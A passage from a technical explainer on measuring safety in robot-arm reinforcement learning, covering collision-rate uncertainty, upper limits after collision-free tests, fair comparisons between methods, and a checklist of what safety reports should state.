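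A good collision score can hide this weakness. The larger collision penalty reduced the collision rate to 1.0 percent with 3 cm pillars, nearly as low as with the safety term, but most episodes still failed with 5.5 cm pillars.

Even the clearances are somewhat uncertain, because the program measures them only once per action. If the hand is 9.6 mm from a pillar at two successive checks and moves 5 cm between them, it could come within 0.7 mm at the midpoint. By the same calculation, a clearance of 47.9 mm shrinks only to about 44 mm, so the uncertainty does not change the conclusion.

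With the safety term, the average route was about 19 percent longer, and the hand failed to reach the goal in 5.7 percent of episodes with 3 cm pillars.

In preliminary runs, each collision ended the episode, and the policy without the safety term reached a collision rate of 100 percent during training. Hao then let the arm pass through the pillars, because comparing against a policy that had failed to learn would not have measured the effect of the safety term. With this change, the policy without the safety term ended training with a collision rate of a few percent. The rule for ending an episode therefore affected what the arm learned as well as its score.

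Hao does not explain the collapse. One possible cause is that the arm loses reward at every step until it reaches the goal. At a distance of 30 cm, it loses about 0.35 points per step if it gets no closer, so it can lose less reward in a crash that ends the episode than by wandering around for 100 steps. The unshielded arm in Thumm and Althoff's experiments had a similar incentive.

Letting the arm continue after a collision also has a drawback. Hao acknowledges that collisions then carry little penalty, so the collision rates describe safety under this particular reward, not physical safety.

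Hao reports that the safety term eliminates collisions during training at least eight times earlier. But this figure comes from tests on 20 goals after every 15,000 training steps, so it leaves out collisions while the arm was exploring between tests, which the TIAGo count would include.

### What zero observed collisions proves

A test without collisions does not prove that the collision rate is zero. If each episode has the same independent probability p of a collision, the probability of n episodes without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5 percent:

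upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Episodes without a collision | Upper limit on the collision rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A policy with a collision rate above the limit would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing the test without a collision. For a quick estimate of the limit, 3 / n is close enough in all of these cases.

Liu and colleagues ran 25 shelf trials on the physical TIAGo++ without a collision, which is compatible with a collision rate of up to 11.3 percent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 trials in a row without a collision, or 14 hours at 17 seconds each, plus the time to reset the shelf. A single collision in the 25 trials would have raised the limit to 17.6 percent.

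Small tests also make it hard to tell which of two methods is safer. Suppose one robot has no collisions in 25 trials and another has two in 25. Even if the robots were equally safe, there would be about a 24 percent chance that, given two collisions in the 50 trials, both involved the second robot.

With 3 cm pillars, Hao's policies with the safety term had no collisions in 1,500 test episodes, 50 for each of 30 seeds. If those episodes were independent, the upper limit on the collision rate would be 0.2 percent. That limit applies only to the conditions of the test. With 5.5 cm pillars, the same policies collided in 5.3 percent of episodes.

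Independence is doubtful here as well, because all the policies tried to reach the same 50 goals. Repeated trials of one policy show only how safe that policy is. Estimating how safe the next policy from the same training method would be takes several training runs, which can vary widely, as the CRAX results showed.

### What must match in a fair comparison

A difference in safety scores may come from the information each method had. Hao compared the learned policies with a conventional planner that could read the position and width of each pillar. The planner never collided and had a safe success rate of 90 percent at every width. The learned policy scored 94.3 percent on the narrower pillars, but Hao does not claim it was better. The difference is about two goals out of 50, and the planner had information that the policy lacked.

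However, extra information does not always help. The policy without the safety term had a collision rate of 6.5 percent with 3 cm pillars. When Hao gave it the pillars' positions and clearances, the rate was 13.5 percent, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Methods tested on the same benchmark can receive different information. In Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues included an option to replace the calculated lidar-like readings with rays traced through the scene. Users can also choose whether to cap the combined cost of each step at 1 or add up all its costs, and a budget of 25 is stricter when the costs are added up.

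Comparisons between methods also have to use the same set of tasks. For researchers with little computing power, Ray and colleagues recommend a smaller set of six environments. On that set, CPO's return was 102 percent of PPO's, compared with 78 percent on all 18 environments. Under the dominance rule, neither Lagrangian method wins on the full set, but TRPO-Lagrangian wins on the smaller one, with a higher return and a normalised cost rate of 0.322 against 0.323 for PPO-Lagrangian. That difference of 0.001 is far too small to trust with three seeds.

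Both methods also need the same budget and the same amount of training. Equal numbers of simulator steps do not always mean equal training, because an off-policy method can learn from each step many times. In their off-policy tests, Tomilin and colleagues gave every method 500 million steps and fixed the off-policy methods' data reuse at an average of 16 times per step.

Tuning effort is harder to equalise. In CRAX, changing one shared setting reordered the methods on the Push task. Hao's study has a smaller imbalance. When Hao repeated the experiment with TD3, an off-policy algorithm, two of the first ten runs with the safety term did not learn the task. Hao retrained those two with twice as many updates per step, but retrained none of the runs without the term. Hao discloses the retraining and left later failures in the results, so readers can judge the effect of the retraining.

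ATACOM's action correction stays on during tests, so its scores describe the policy and the correction together. In the earlier example of a robot 1 cm from a wall, the policy could safely command 1 m/s towards the wall with ATACOM on, but with it off the robot would hit the wall in a hundredth of a second. Testing the combination is reasonable if the real robot will always use it. But the result doesn't show that the policy has learned to avoid walls, and it isn't directly comparable with the score of a policy that runs alone.

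The scale of the commands can also affect these methods. Ray and colleagues scale every command in Safety Gym to run from −1 to 1, and they warn that action correction can be sensitive to such choices. For a safety layer, the scale determines which safe action is nearest. If one unit of the turning command produces a sharper turn, the layer can avoid an obstacle with a smaller change to that command, so it may steer where it would otherwise have braked.

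### What a report should state

A report that compares policies for safety should state:

- which events add cost, which parts of the robot the program checks, and how often it checks them
- what ends an episode early, and how many episodes ended that way
- the average cost and the collision-free rate, alongside the return or success rate
- the peak force or the damage, if some contacts are harmless
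- the collisions or cost over the whole of training, including any warm-up
- the budget, the number of training steps and seeds, and how much tuning each method had
- what each method knows about the obstacles, and whether action correction stays on during tests
- the number of test episodes, with an upper limit on the collision rate if there were no collisions
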